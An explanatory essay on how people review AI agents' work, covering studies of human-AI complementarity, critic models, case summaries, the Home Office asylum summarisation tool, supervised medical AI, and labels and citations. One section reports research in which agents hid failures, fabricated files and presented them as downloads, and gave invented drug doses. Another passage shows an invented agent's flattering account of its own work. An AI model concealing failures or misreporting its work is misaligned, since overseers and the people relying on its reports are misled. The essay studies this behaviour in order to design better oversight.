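A later study that went beyond fact-checking to several tasks found much less encouraging results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions on science, facts, long stories and logic puzzles, as well as conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. (Rishub Jain led this project too, so it is not a fully independent check.) OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and more than 420 people answered them without help.

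On the test questions, the AI scored 68.9% and the human majority 49.9%. Dividing the questions between the AI and the humans according to confidence raised the score to 69.3%, or about four more right answers out of 952 than the AI alone. The study was far too small for such a gain to be distinguishable from zero.

Dividing the questions between people and the AI could not have improved accuracy much. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect division would have reached about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

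The questions the AI was least sure about were mostly hard for people too. On the 122 test questions where its confidence was lowest, the AI scored 37.7% and individuals without help scored 28.4%, so handing those questions to people would have lowered accuracy. Dividing the work had succeeded in the fact-checking study because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's as the sentences got harder. An organisation that sends its agent's low-confidence cases to reviewers is assuming that its reviewers' accuracy also falls less than the agent's on harder cases, and it should check this before writing rules for referring cases.

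Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the low-confidence questions that the AI had answered correctly, this raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the low-confidence questions it had answered wrongly, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, but that gain of 5.3 points was not statistically significant (the interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13).

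The researchers read this as over-reliance. It is weaker evidence than the fact-checking result, because people did no worse on the AI's mistakes than they had without help. When the AI is wrong, its suggestions often don't include the right answer, so they can't be expected to help much. Stronger evidence is that people adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time even when the AI was wrong. They were then right 22% of the time, compared with 29% for people who rejected the suggestions. But the questions were very hard, and many of the people who adopted a suggestion might have got them wrong anyway.

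Offering two answers may not prevent anchoring. When the researchers went through individual questions, they found signs that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

The best argument for showing a verdict comes from the same reading of cases, which found that suggestions helped most when they were easy to check. Someone who has to find one detail in a long story does better with a specific answer to look for, and some people who would have dismissed an assistant's behaviour as harmless looked again after the AI called it suspicious. A tool might get the same benefit by showing what to check without the AI's conclusion, for example "the policy does not say when the 30 days begin", but neither study tested that.

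### Critiques written by an AI

An older idea is to have an AI look for faults in the work and describe them to the reviewer. The best-known example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that attached comments to specific lines of code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

The researchers needed mistakes whose location they knew, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent around 50 minutes on a typical example. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they produced reviews about as complete as its own, with fewer invented problems. They mostly filtered CriticGPT's list, often deleting comments or keeping them unchanged and less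 often adding new ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second person found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference comes from selection, since people with critiques reviewed only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, although a critic is meant to direct reviewers' attention to such answers.

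Jain and colleagues later pointed out that CriticGPT beat individual people, but people working with it did not beat CriticGPT alone. They also note that debate, in which AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, has helped only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

One of their displays was a simple debate, in which people saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This prevented over-reliance but didn't help people when the AI was right, and overall accuracy was 64.9%, significantly below the 73.3% with quotations. The test put debate at a disadvantage, because the team had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and the display held twice as much text as the next longest one, so many people may have ignored it.

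At the refund desk, a critic program could still search for records that contradict the agent's conclusion, such as the support chat of 20 May. But a critique is also a verdict, against the agent, and a reviewer who trusts it too much will overturn correct recommendations because of faults the critic made up.

### Slower to read, and still chosen by an AI

Two objections to showing only the evidence remain. The first is that it can take reviewers longer. In the fact-checking study, every form of help made people slower than no help. They took longest with search results alone, and quotations also added a lot of time. In the follow-up with quotations, people took about four minutes to rate each sentence. If hiding the recommendation added two minutes to each of the 120 exceptions at the invented refund desk, it would take up 4 of the reviewers' 26 hours.

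A written explanation can reduce how much of the evidence people read. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a series of claims or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's level of certainty, and could open two evidence documents. Among people who got no written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% or 57% of those who got one, depending on the type of explanation.

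The people with explanations read less, but they were not measurably more likely to follow a wrong verdict. All the groups did so roughly a third of the time. This is a partial defence of explanations, but even the group without them saw a verdict with a confidence figure, which was enough to cause over-reliance in the DeepMind study. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would have done if the tool had hidden the verdict.

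Warren and colleagues show that it matters where the evidence is. About two thirds of their participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies that offered links to outside pages. Reviewers will use the delivery record more if a refund tool shows it on the same page than if the tool links to the courier's website.

The other, more serious objection is that the AI still chooses what to show when its verdict is hidden, and an AI that has reached the wrong conclusion may well pick out evidence for it. The DeepMind results are reassuring up to a point, since people who saw only quotations did no worse on the sentences that the AI had mislabelled. But the researchers did not separately test misleading quotations. They sorted the sentences by whether the label was right, and an AI can attach a wrong label to good quotations. Their participants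 could also search the web, which a refund reviewer with 13 minutes may not have time to do. People can also be poor judges of selected evidence. The Copenhagen participants were not told where the evidence came from, and they sometimes trusted it more because it contained statistics.

The other form of help that Xu and colleagues tested gave the wrong answer to all 17 test questions about deceptive behaviour. The AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to people, and then put together a final answer. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. The assisting AI wrote ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so even perfect answers from people would not have affected the result.

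A refund tool could fail in the same way. If the agent recommends refusing a refund and shows only the records behind that recommendation, the reviewer will probably refuse it too, even if the tool hides the recommendation. So at least some of the evidence should come from a fixed list that the agent can't change, such as the customer's message, every relevant date and every recent contact with support.

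An agent's verdict is also harder to hide than a fact-checker's, because agents act on their verdicts. The reviewer has to know that the agent cancelled the return label, even though this reveals its decision. The tool could show such actions last, or ask for her own judgement before showing them. In many other tasks, the verdict is the work itself, so the tool can't hide it. For example, nobody can review the aquarium savings without seeing the agent's figure. The tool can still leave out a second AI's opinion of that figure, including the green check marks beside each requirement.

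## How is a case summary made, and what can it get wrong?

Even when a tool hides the agent's verdict, an AI system still chooses what the reviewer reads, and a case summary gives it the most control over that choice. In the invented coffee machine case, the full record contains an order, a delivery record, the customer's messages, the returns policy, the warranty and a log of everything the agent did. The summary might be 120 words long.

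### From the record to the summary

A program first selects the documents. If it collects only those filed under the order number, it will miss a support chat filed under the customer's email address, and later steps can't recover it. A language model then extracts facts from the selected documents, such as dates, sums, reported faults and what the customer wants.

Next, the system sorts the facts into a fixed structure. At a refund desk, this could be a form with fields for the request, the fault, the relevant dates and earlier contacts with support. If the earlier contacts are missing, a reviewer can see the empty field, but might not notice the omission in a paragraph. A field can still be wrong because the source record is wrong. In a clinic study, two patients wanted help with something other than the reason for the visit recorded in their charts.

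The model then drafts the text, and the order of drafting matters. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google medical system that first writes down what the patient reported and any measurements taken. It uses those sections to work out possible diagnoses, then writes a plan, and finally a message to the patient. The steps are meant to keep the model from overlooking facts in the middle of a long conversation. But if a symptom is missing from the first section, it may be missing from the reasoning too.

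The last step is to check the draft against the record. The person whose case it is can do this, as can someone else or a second program. Before g-AMIE ends an interview, it reads a summary back to the patient and asks for corrections, but the patient never checks the note for the doctor, which g-AMIE writes afterwards. A refund desk could send the customer two lines that begin "We understand that...", because the customer is one of the few people who could spot a missing fact without reading the file.

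Small losses at each step add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relevant fact has a 97% chance of surviving selection, 95% of surviving extraction and 95% of surviving drafting. It then reaches the summary with probability

$$0.97 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.875$$

If a case depends on five such facts and the losses are independent, the summary contains all five only about 51% of the time. In practice, one missing document removes several facts at once, so the share of complete summaries would be somewhat higher. But a firm could test each of the three steps separately, be satisfied with every result, and still have summaries that often lack an important fact.

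### Five faulty drafts of one refund summary

Each row below comes from a different invented draft for the coffee machine case.

| Error | Text of the draft | Content of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "The customer did not send photographs when asked." | Nobody asked her for photographs. |
| Wrong attribution | "The customer believes limescale caused the leak." | A support employee suggested limescale. She replied that she uses filtered water. |
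| Omission | The draft does not mention the support chat of 20 May. | She reported the leak in that chat, within 30 days on either count. |
| Slanted emphasis | "Refund of £240 requested 36 days after the order, under a 30-day policy. Delivery was on 6 May. She mentions a leak." | Every statement is correct, but the fault comes last and sounds like an afterthought. |
| Flattering account | "The agent reviewed the evidence of damage and found none." | The log contains one search, of the attachments to the refund form. |

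The reviewer can catch an invented or misattributed statement by looking it up, if she thinks to do so. Slanted emphasis is harder to catch because every statement she looks up is correct, and each check may make her trust the draft more.

With an omission, she has no statement to look up. Let $S$ be the set of statements in the summary, $T$ the statements that the record supports, and $R$ the facts in the record that bear on the decision. Two measures of quality are then

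$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S|} \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|R|}$$

The reviewer can see $S$, so she can estimate accuracy by checking a few statements. To estimate completeness she needs $R$, which she can learn only by reading the record, and that takes the 20 minutes the summary was supposed to save. Links from statements to their sources help her check accuracy but don't help her find facts the summary left out.

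An omission can also make the rest of a summary more convincing. Vedadi and colleagues found that, in one of its notes, g-AMIE had missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then cited the absence of that pain as a reason an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A doctor who read only the note would have found the reasoning sound.

A second program can help if it extracts facts from the record without seeing the first program's list. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing some animals and then counting the marked ones in a second catch. The same calculation works here. If one program finds $a$ relevant facts, another finds $b$, and $m$ facts appear on both lists, the estimated total is

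$$\hat{N} = \frac{a\,b}{m}$$

With 9 facts on one list, 8 on the other and 6 on both (invented numbers again), the estimate is 12. The two lists together contain 11, so about one fact is probably missing from both. The method assumes that the programs miss different things, but two language models often overlook the same awkward passage, which makes $m$ too large and the estimate too low. A firm should therefore use the estimate only as a warning that facts may be missing, and still have people read some cases in full.

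### When the agent describes its own work

The flattering account in the table is a separate problem because reviewers judge the agent using material it supplies. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how agents report their failures. Their term, "agentic upward deception", comes from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors.

They wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. Each task included an ordinary problem, like a file that would not open or did not contain the answer. No instruction encouraged the agent to lie. They ran 11 language models as agents and had GPT-5 judge whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

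| What went wrong | Average share of cases in which the agent concealed it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | 63% | 28% to 98% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76% | 55% to 90% |
| The file was unreadable, and a similar one lay beside it | 54% (used the similar file without disclosing it) | 3% to 90% |
| The agent had no tool to download the file | 72% | 30% to 98% |
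| The file did not exist online | about 60% | 0% to 83% |

When agents could not download a file, they sometimes wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. This happened in 22% of tasks without a download tool and about 45% of tasks where the file did not exist. The judge counted a run as honest if the answer or the file contained any hint that the content was made up, so these figures are more likely too low than too high.

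The formal definition is simple. Let $g$ be the goal, $\tau$ the full history of the run and $R_f$ the final report. The function $\Phi$ equals 1 if the task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. Upward deception occurs when

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

The report describes success when the agent's history points to failure. The definition does not mention intent, so it also covers an agent that did not notice the problem, and "deception" is a strong word for that. But some of the logs are hard to explain as innocent mistakes. One agent that searched for a drug dose recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

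Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and that a failed tool usually returns only a brief error message with no instructions on what to do next. The agent then carries on as if the step had worked.

The percentages don't measure how often a firm's agent makes false reports, because the researchers made something go wrong in every task. If an agent's tools fail in 2% of cases and the agent conceals 60% of those failures, about 1.2% of its reports conceal a failure. All 11 models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained against this sort of deception, never concealed the problem when the file did not exist online. But when it had no download tool, it failed to report the problem in 72.5% of tasks, so the training had not generalised far.

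Many of the tasks that Guo and colleagues set required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When they removed that requirement for three of the models, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one version of DeepSeek, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An agent told to reply with a single letter has no room to confess, so "deception" may be an unfair description of some of the original results. A firm's summary form should therefore accept "not found" or "could not check" in every field. Otherwise, the fixed structure that is supposed to reveal gaps will encourage the agent to fill them.

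Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also helped. With the same three models, concealment fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. The instruction is worth including and takes only one or two sentences, but a reviewer can't rely on reports from agents that still hide at least a quarter of their failures.

Something other than the agent therefore has to check the summary, starting from records the agent cannot write. A second language model that condenses the agent's final report will repeat any false statements in it. Even checking the agent's sources can fail. If the agent invented a delivery record, saved it as a file and then read the file, the log would contain a normal reading step and a link in the summary would open a real document. The checking program should get the delivery record from the courier or the firm's own database, and treat any file the agent created as another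 claim by the agent.

A simple comparison with the log is enough to verify claims about the agent's own actions, such as "checked the warranty", and it doesn't require a language model.

### The asylum pilots

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has tried AI summaries on asylum cases, where far more than £240 is at stake. An official deciding a claim may have to read an interview transcript of 50 pages or more. The ministry's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense the transcript. Although the tool is a summariser rather than an agent, its readers face the same problem.

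The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in May and June, and 45 used it in September and October. In each pilot, 15 others worked without it. The ministry chose the two participating units because they were available, so the units may not represent the rest of the service. Participants logged their own cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without.

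People with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Participants reported these times themselves, and the times don't include the work of the technical specialists who checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it.

Those specialists judged 9% of the summaries to be inaccurate or incomplete. The ministry removed these summaries from the pilot, and staff handled those cases in the usual way.

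Quality assessors reviewed a sample from both groups to see whether the tool affected decisions. A similar proportion passed in each, and the Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect decision quality. But nobody in the pilot decided a case with a summary that the specialists had rejected, so the comparison does not measure what happens when a caseworker receives one of the rejected 9%. That was the main risk of using the tool without the specialists' check. An experiment on closed cases could have measured it without endangering any applicant.

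The evidence is thin even for the accepted summaries, because the evaluation does not report how many decisions it sampled or the pass rates. A reader therefore cannot tell how large a drop in quality the assessors would have noticed.

Twenty-six people answered the survey after the first pilot, a response rate of 43%. Of these, 20 (77%) felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, 11 (42%) felt it gave the right amount of information, and 6 (23%) were not fully confident in it. Only six people answered after the second pilot, a response rate of 13%, and the ministry left their answers out.

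The ministry interviewed people to check for over-reliance on summaries, and none of them thought a summary had influenced their decision. Interviews are poor evidence of this, because someone who knew that a summary had misled them would have corrected the mistake.

Staff finished a third sooner with the summaries, even though they still had to read the evidence and the tool officially replaced no part of the process. Perhaps the summary worked as a refresher and made the transcript easier to follow, as users reported, which would be a real gain in efficiency. Or perhaps some people read less of the transcript, which would mean that the summary had replaced the record. The evaluation's results fit either explanation. Some users reported saving little time because the summaries had no references to the transcript. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot simple.

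### What is known about the rollout

The tool went into use on 27 April 2026. An MP had asked what the ministry was doing to keep incomplete or inaccurate summaries from caseworkers. In a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), the minister replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence, that regular quality checks cover whether they have considered every document, and that the ministry was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback. The answer does not describe any screening before use.

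Most of what has become public since then comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 and based on ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. It identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. It also objects that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the summaries.

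The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports a two-stage check of AI summaries of asylum interviews. Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed at the first stage (45 summaries, according to Illingworth (2026), *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*). At the second stage, the experts examined 56 summaries and failed 30.

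The campaigners compare the 22% failure rate with the pilot's 9%. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true rate would lie between roughly 17% and 28%, so chance alone would not explain the difference. But nobody outside the ministry knows what counted as a failure, and stricter experts could have produced the increase. It is also unclear how the ministry chose the 56 summaries for the second stage. If it picked ones that already looked doubtful, the second-stage failure rate of 54% would not apply to summaries in general. The Open Rights Group divides the 30 second-stage failures by all 203 summaries to get 15%.

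The group also complains that the experts checked only 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. The 203 cases they checked are enough to measure the share of unfit summaries, since the precision of a sample depends on its size and hardly at all on its share of the total. But checking so few cases gave applicants almost no protection. If between 15% and 22% of the 70,000 summaries were unfit for use, that is between 10,000 and 15,500 summaries, and the experts found at most 45 of them in the first stage.

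Whether those summaries harmed anyone depends on what caseworkers read. Illingworth writes that the summary is what the decision-maker "actually reads", whereas Norris says that reading all the evidence is required. Neither offers evidence of what caseworkers do on a busy day. Logging how long each caseworker keeps the transcript open would provide some.

The overall figures show no clear sign of the promised speed. According to the campaigners' analysis, the average number of initial asylum decisions a month from April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Many other things affect those figures, so they aren't evidence that the tool slowed anyone down, but they do show that a saving of 23 minutes per case can be too small to notice in a process that takes months.

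In late October, Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relayed news that the borders inspectorate had asked campaigners for more information while planning next year's inspections. A year earlier, the inspectorate had found that one of the Home Office's AI tools varied in effectiveness and reliability. The Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make the decisions and has promised to publish updated evaluations.

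### A doctor who supervises an AI interviewer

Vedadi and colleagues at Google designed g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, so that the reviewer has the summary and the record on the same screen. g-AMIE interviews a patient by text chat but must not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second program checks each of its replies for medical advice before the patient sees it and can have the reply rewritten up to three times. A doctor later reviews the case and decides what to tell the patient.

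The note follows SOAP, a format that doctors have used for decades. Its sections are subjective (the patient's own account), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (possible diagnoses) and plan. The researchers developed the review screen with ten doctors. It shows the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message but not the transcript. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

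To test the system, the researchers wrote 60 scenarios for actors to play. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow the same rule as g-AMIE against giving advice, and they weren't used to working that way. Experienced doctors supervised all the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent doctors then rated the results.

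Supervision took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text. That comparison is approximate because it uses times from an earlier study. Supervising g-AMIE took slightly longer than supervising the human interviewers, probably because its notes were longer.

The supervising doctors accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without changes, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Vedadi and colleagues reported that g-AMIE invented details at a rate of 12.5%, while the two groups of clinicians misremembered details at rates of 21% and 14.3%. The supervising doctors were consistently able to correct the invented details.

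Yet their edits did not improve g-AMIE's diagnoses overall. According to the independent doctors, editing improved diagnostic quality in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. For the two groups of human interviewers, it improved quality in 12 and 10 scenarios respectively. This is partly expected, because g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better and had more room to get worse. The supervisors had no training for the task and often shortened notes by cutting text, including the reasons for a diagnosis. In 26 of the 60 scenarios, the independent doctors thought the supervisor had not edited g-AMIE's message appropriately.

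Doctors disagree about such things, so the raters could be wrong. Still, the result gives firms a reason not to count edits as proof of careful review. These reviewers had the full record beside the summary and made many changes they considered important, but on average the diagnoses were no better than before.

The doctors did notice some omissions, and often added missing tests or advice to seek more urgent care. An experienced doctor knows what a plan for chest pain should contain, so she notices when something is missing. She doesn't know what the patient's own account should contain, because only the patient and the transcript can supply it. Similarly, a refund reviewer will notice that a summary leaves out the warranty check, but not that it leaves out the customer's complaint from two weeks earlier.

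A supervisor who compared every line of the note with the transcript would still miss anything the interviewer never asked about. The scenarios came with lists of warning signs to ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them, compared with 40% and 52% for the human groups. The target was never 100%, because good clinicians don't ask about everything on such a list.

### A trial with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial of another version of AMIE with real patients at a clinic in Boston. In the trial, 100 adults chatted with the system up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Their doctors received the transcript and an automatically written summary.

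The trial differed from the supervision experiment in that the doctors saw the patients themselves and did not have to decide from a note, AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, and there was no comparison group. A doctor also watched every conversation live. None of these observers had to stop a conversation, but one corrected AMIE when it described a patient's past surgery as a future one.

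AMIE's possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases that Brodeur and colleagues could follow up, and its first suggestion was right in 55. The survey of doctors is more useful to anyone who designs summaries. Most doctors found the document useful, but in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, about a quarter, doctors said they had not had a chance to review the transcript or the summary before the appointment. Doctors who were too busy to fill in the survey may well have read even less.

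## What should a summary disclose about its author, sources and limits?

A reviewer with 13 minutes can't check every line of a summary against the record, so she has to choose which lines to check. A short note beside the summary could help if it identified who wrote the text, where each statement came from and what the writer didn't look at. Many products include only a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes", which doesn't help her choose because it applies equally to every summary.

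### Three disclosures for one refund

A summary should include which system wrote it, when it was written, and what a person changed afterwards. The reviewer needs to know whose account she is reading, most of all when the agent is describing its own work. The time lets her check whether any new information has arrived since.

A source link connects a statement to the passage that supports it, so a reviewer can check the statement without searching the file. Only a description of the summary's limits can point her to an omission. It covers what the system did not read, what it looked for and did not find, what it was unsure of and what it assumed.

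In the invented coffee machine case, a bare label would read "This summary was generated by AI". A useful disclosure might look like this:

| Disclosure | Text beside the summary (all details invented) | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The refund agent wrote this on 3 June at 14:10. A support employee changed "wants to return item" to "reports a leak" at 14:32. Open the first draft. | Treat "checked for damage" as the agent's own claim, and look for messages that came in after 14:10. |
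| Sources | "Delivered on 6 May": courier's record. "Returns within 30 days": returns policy, paragraph 2. "Too late": no source, the agent's conclusion. | Check the two facts in seconds and spend her time on the conclusion. |
| Limits | Not opened: support chat of 20 May, warranty. Not found: photographs (searched the refund form only). Assumed: the 30 days run from the order. From delivery, the request is in time. | Open the chat, ask for photographs, and decide how to count the days. |

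A program can write much of the last row without a language model. If $K$ is the set of records the firm holds about the case and $L$ is the set that the log shows the agent opening, the unread records are

$$U = K \setminus L$$

This works only if $K$ is complete and includes, for example, the chat filed under the customer's email address.

The disclosure is nearly as long as the summary, which is a drawback. I would put the limits that could change the result at the top and leave the rest one click away.

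### Does the word "AI" make people check?

The main evidence for plainly labelling machine-written work is a small laboratory study from 2024, described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). The 28 software developers in the study could not reliably recognise machine-generated code by themselves. When the researchers told them that a machine had written the code, they searched and verified more, and they repaired the code better.

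Larger studies have been less encouraging. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change labelled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) also found that disclosing AI use did not change how reviewers rated the code or its author's competence. The experiment was large enough to detect the penalty an earlier study had found, but some participants may have missed the label. Among those who left written comments, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the label was there, compared with 7 of 236 when it wasn't.

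These results don't directly contradict each other. The 28 developers had to repair the code and could look things up, so they could act on their suspicion. Ratings also measure something different from the number of bugs a person finds.

Members of the public seem to consider text less accurate when it is labelled as AI-generated. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults, half of whom saw a label on an AI-generated article. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that people could still believe political messages labelled as AI-generated.

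Even if a label did make reviewers warier, it couldn't tell them where to be wary. At the invented refund desk, an AI system writes every summary, so the label appears on the wrong ones and the right ones alike:

$$\frac{P(\text{label}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{label}\mid\text{right})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

A label that appears on nearly every summary does little to help a reviewer judge which ones are likely to contain errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the related point that people may stop noticing such a label.

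A label that says what the AI did and what a person did is more informative than "AI-generated". *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites research in which readers discounted AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and the label "AI-generated" did harm mainly when readers took it to mean full automation. If an employee has rewritten half of an AI's summary, both labelling it "AI-generated" and leaving it unlabelled would mislead readers.

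Longer warnings have a similar weakness. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or one of four sets of cards about the risks of using language models for health information. The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation ($d = -0.45$). Only people who already knew more about AI became more confident about when to rely on a model. The study didn't measure whether people made better decisions.

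### Citations, including useless ones

The evidence for linking to sources is stronger. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person saw some answers alone, some with three clickable sources, some with an explanation and some with both.

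| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence when it was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Showing people sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones, which few interventions do. But people who saw sources still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, and they felt more confident than people who saw none. Adding an explanation removed most of the protection against wrong answers. This is a problem for case summaries, which usually include both sources and an explanation.

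The study's conditions also favored sources. Kim and colleagues found that all the sources were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate, so someone who opened one had a good chance of discovering the AI's mistake. By contrast, an agent that has misunderstood a case will often link to the records that misled it. Even in the study, most people (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could.

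*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations affect people's trust in a chatbot's answers, including when the citations are irrelevant. In the study, 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw relevant search results as citations, while others saw web addresses left over from other participants' questions.

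Citations raised people's trust in answers, but five raised it no more than one did. Ding and colleagues state in their summary that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. When people checked a random citation, the answer's trust score averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73). An irrelevant link therefore seems to raise trust somewhat until someone checks it. People checked citations, by moving the mouse over the number to see the address, in only 9.8% of the answers that had any. The study measured trust, not mistakes, so it can't show how many wrong answers a reviewer would accept because of an irrelevant link.

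### A source that exists may not support the claim

A summary can link to a genuine record that doesn't support its claim. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, gives an example. An AI summary referred to a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, but only because the patient had tolerated the lower dose. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worsening. A link to the prescription would have confirmed the increase without revealing that the stated reason was false.

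Software can easily check that a source exists by opening the link and looking for the quoted words, as the fact-checking system in the Google DeepMind study did. It needs several more steps to check whether the source supports the claim.

The tool first splits each sentence into single claims, since a sentence such as "the dose went up because control was worsening" can contain one true claim and one false one. It then gives a second model one claim and the linked passage, with a few sentences on either side. It withholds the rest of the summary so that the model can't use the agent's argument as a substitute for evidence in the passage. The model outputs "supports", "contradicts" or "does not settle it". Ordinary code should compare dates and sums, because it does so more reliably than a model. The tool then shows the reviewer each failed claim next to its passage.

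At the refund desk, the problem to watch for is a cited source that doesn't settle the summary's claim. For example, a summary might say that a request came too late and link to the returns policy. The policy mentions 30 days but not when they begin, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the request was late.

The checker will also make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 120 daily exceptions contain 960 linked claims and that 3% of these claims, about 29, are unsupported. A checker that catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 70 claims a day, of which about 23 would be unsupported. It would pass about six unsupported claims, and the reviewer would have less reason to look at them than before.

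A firm can measure those two rates by planting mismatches, for example by swapping the links of two claims in the same case. It should also change a few reasons and dates by hand, because a swapped link is much easier to spot than a false reason.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A summary's limits can include doubt about the statements it makes. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested whether expressing such doubt helps. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

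| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "There is uncertainty, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | not applicable | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge raised accuracy by nine points. The impersonal hedge made no significant difference, but the two hedges didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so I wouldn't tell a designer that the word "I" is essential.

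The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no hint about which answers were wrong. The improvement must therefore have come from people thinking or checking more. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Their accuracy rose to roughly that of people who had no AI, so the hedges mostly offset the harm done by the AI's wrong answers.

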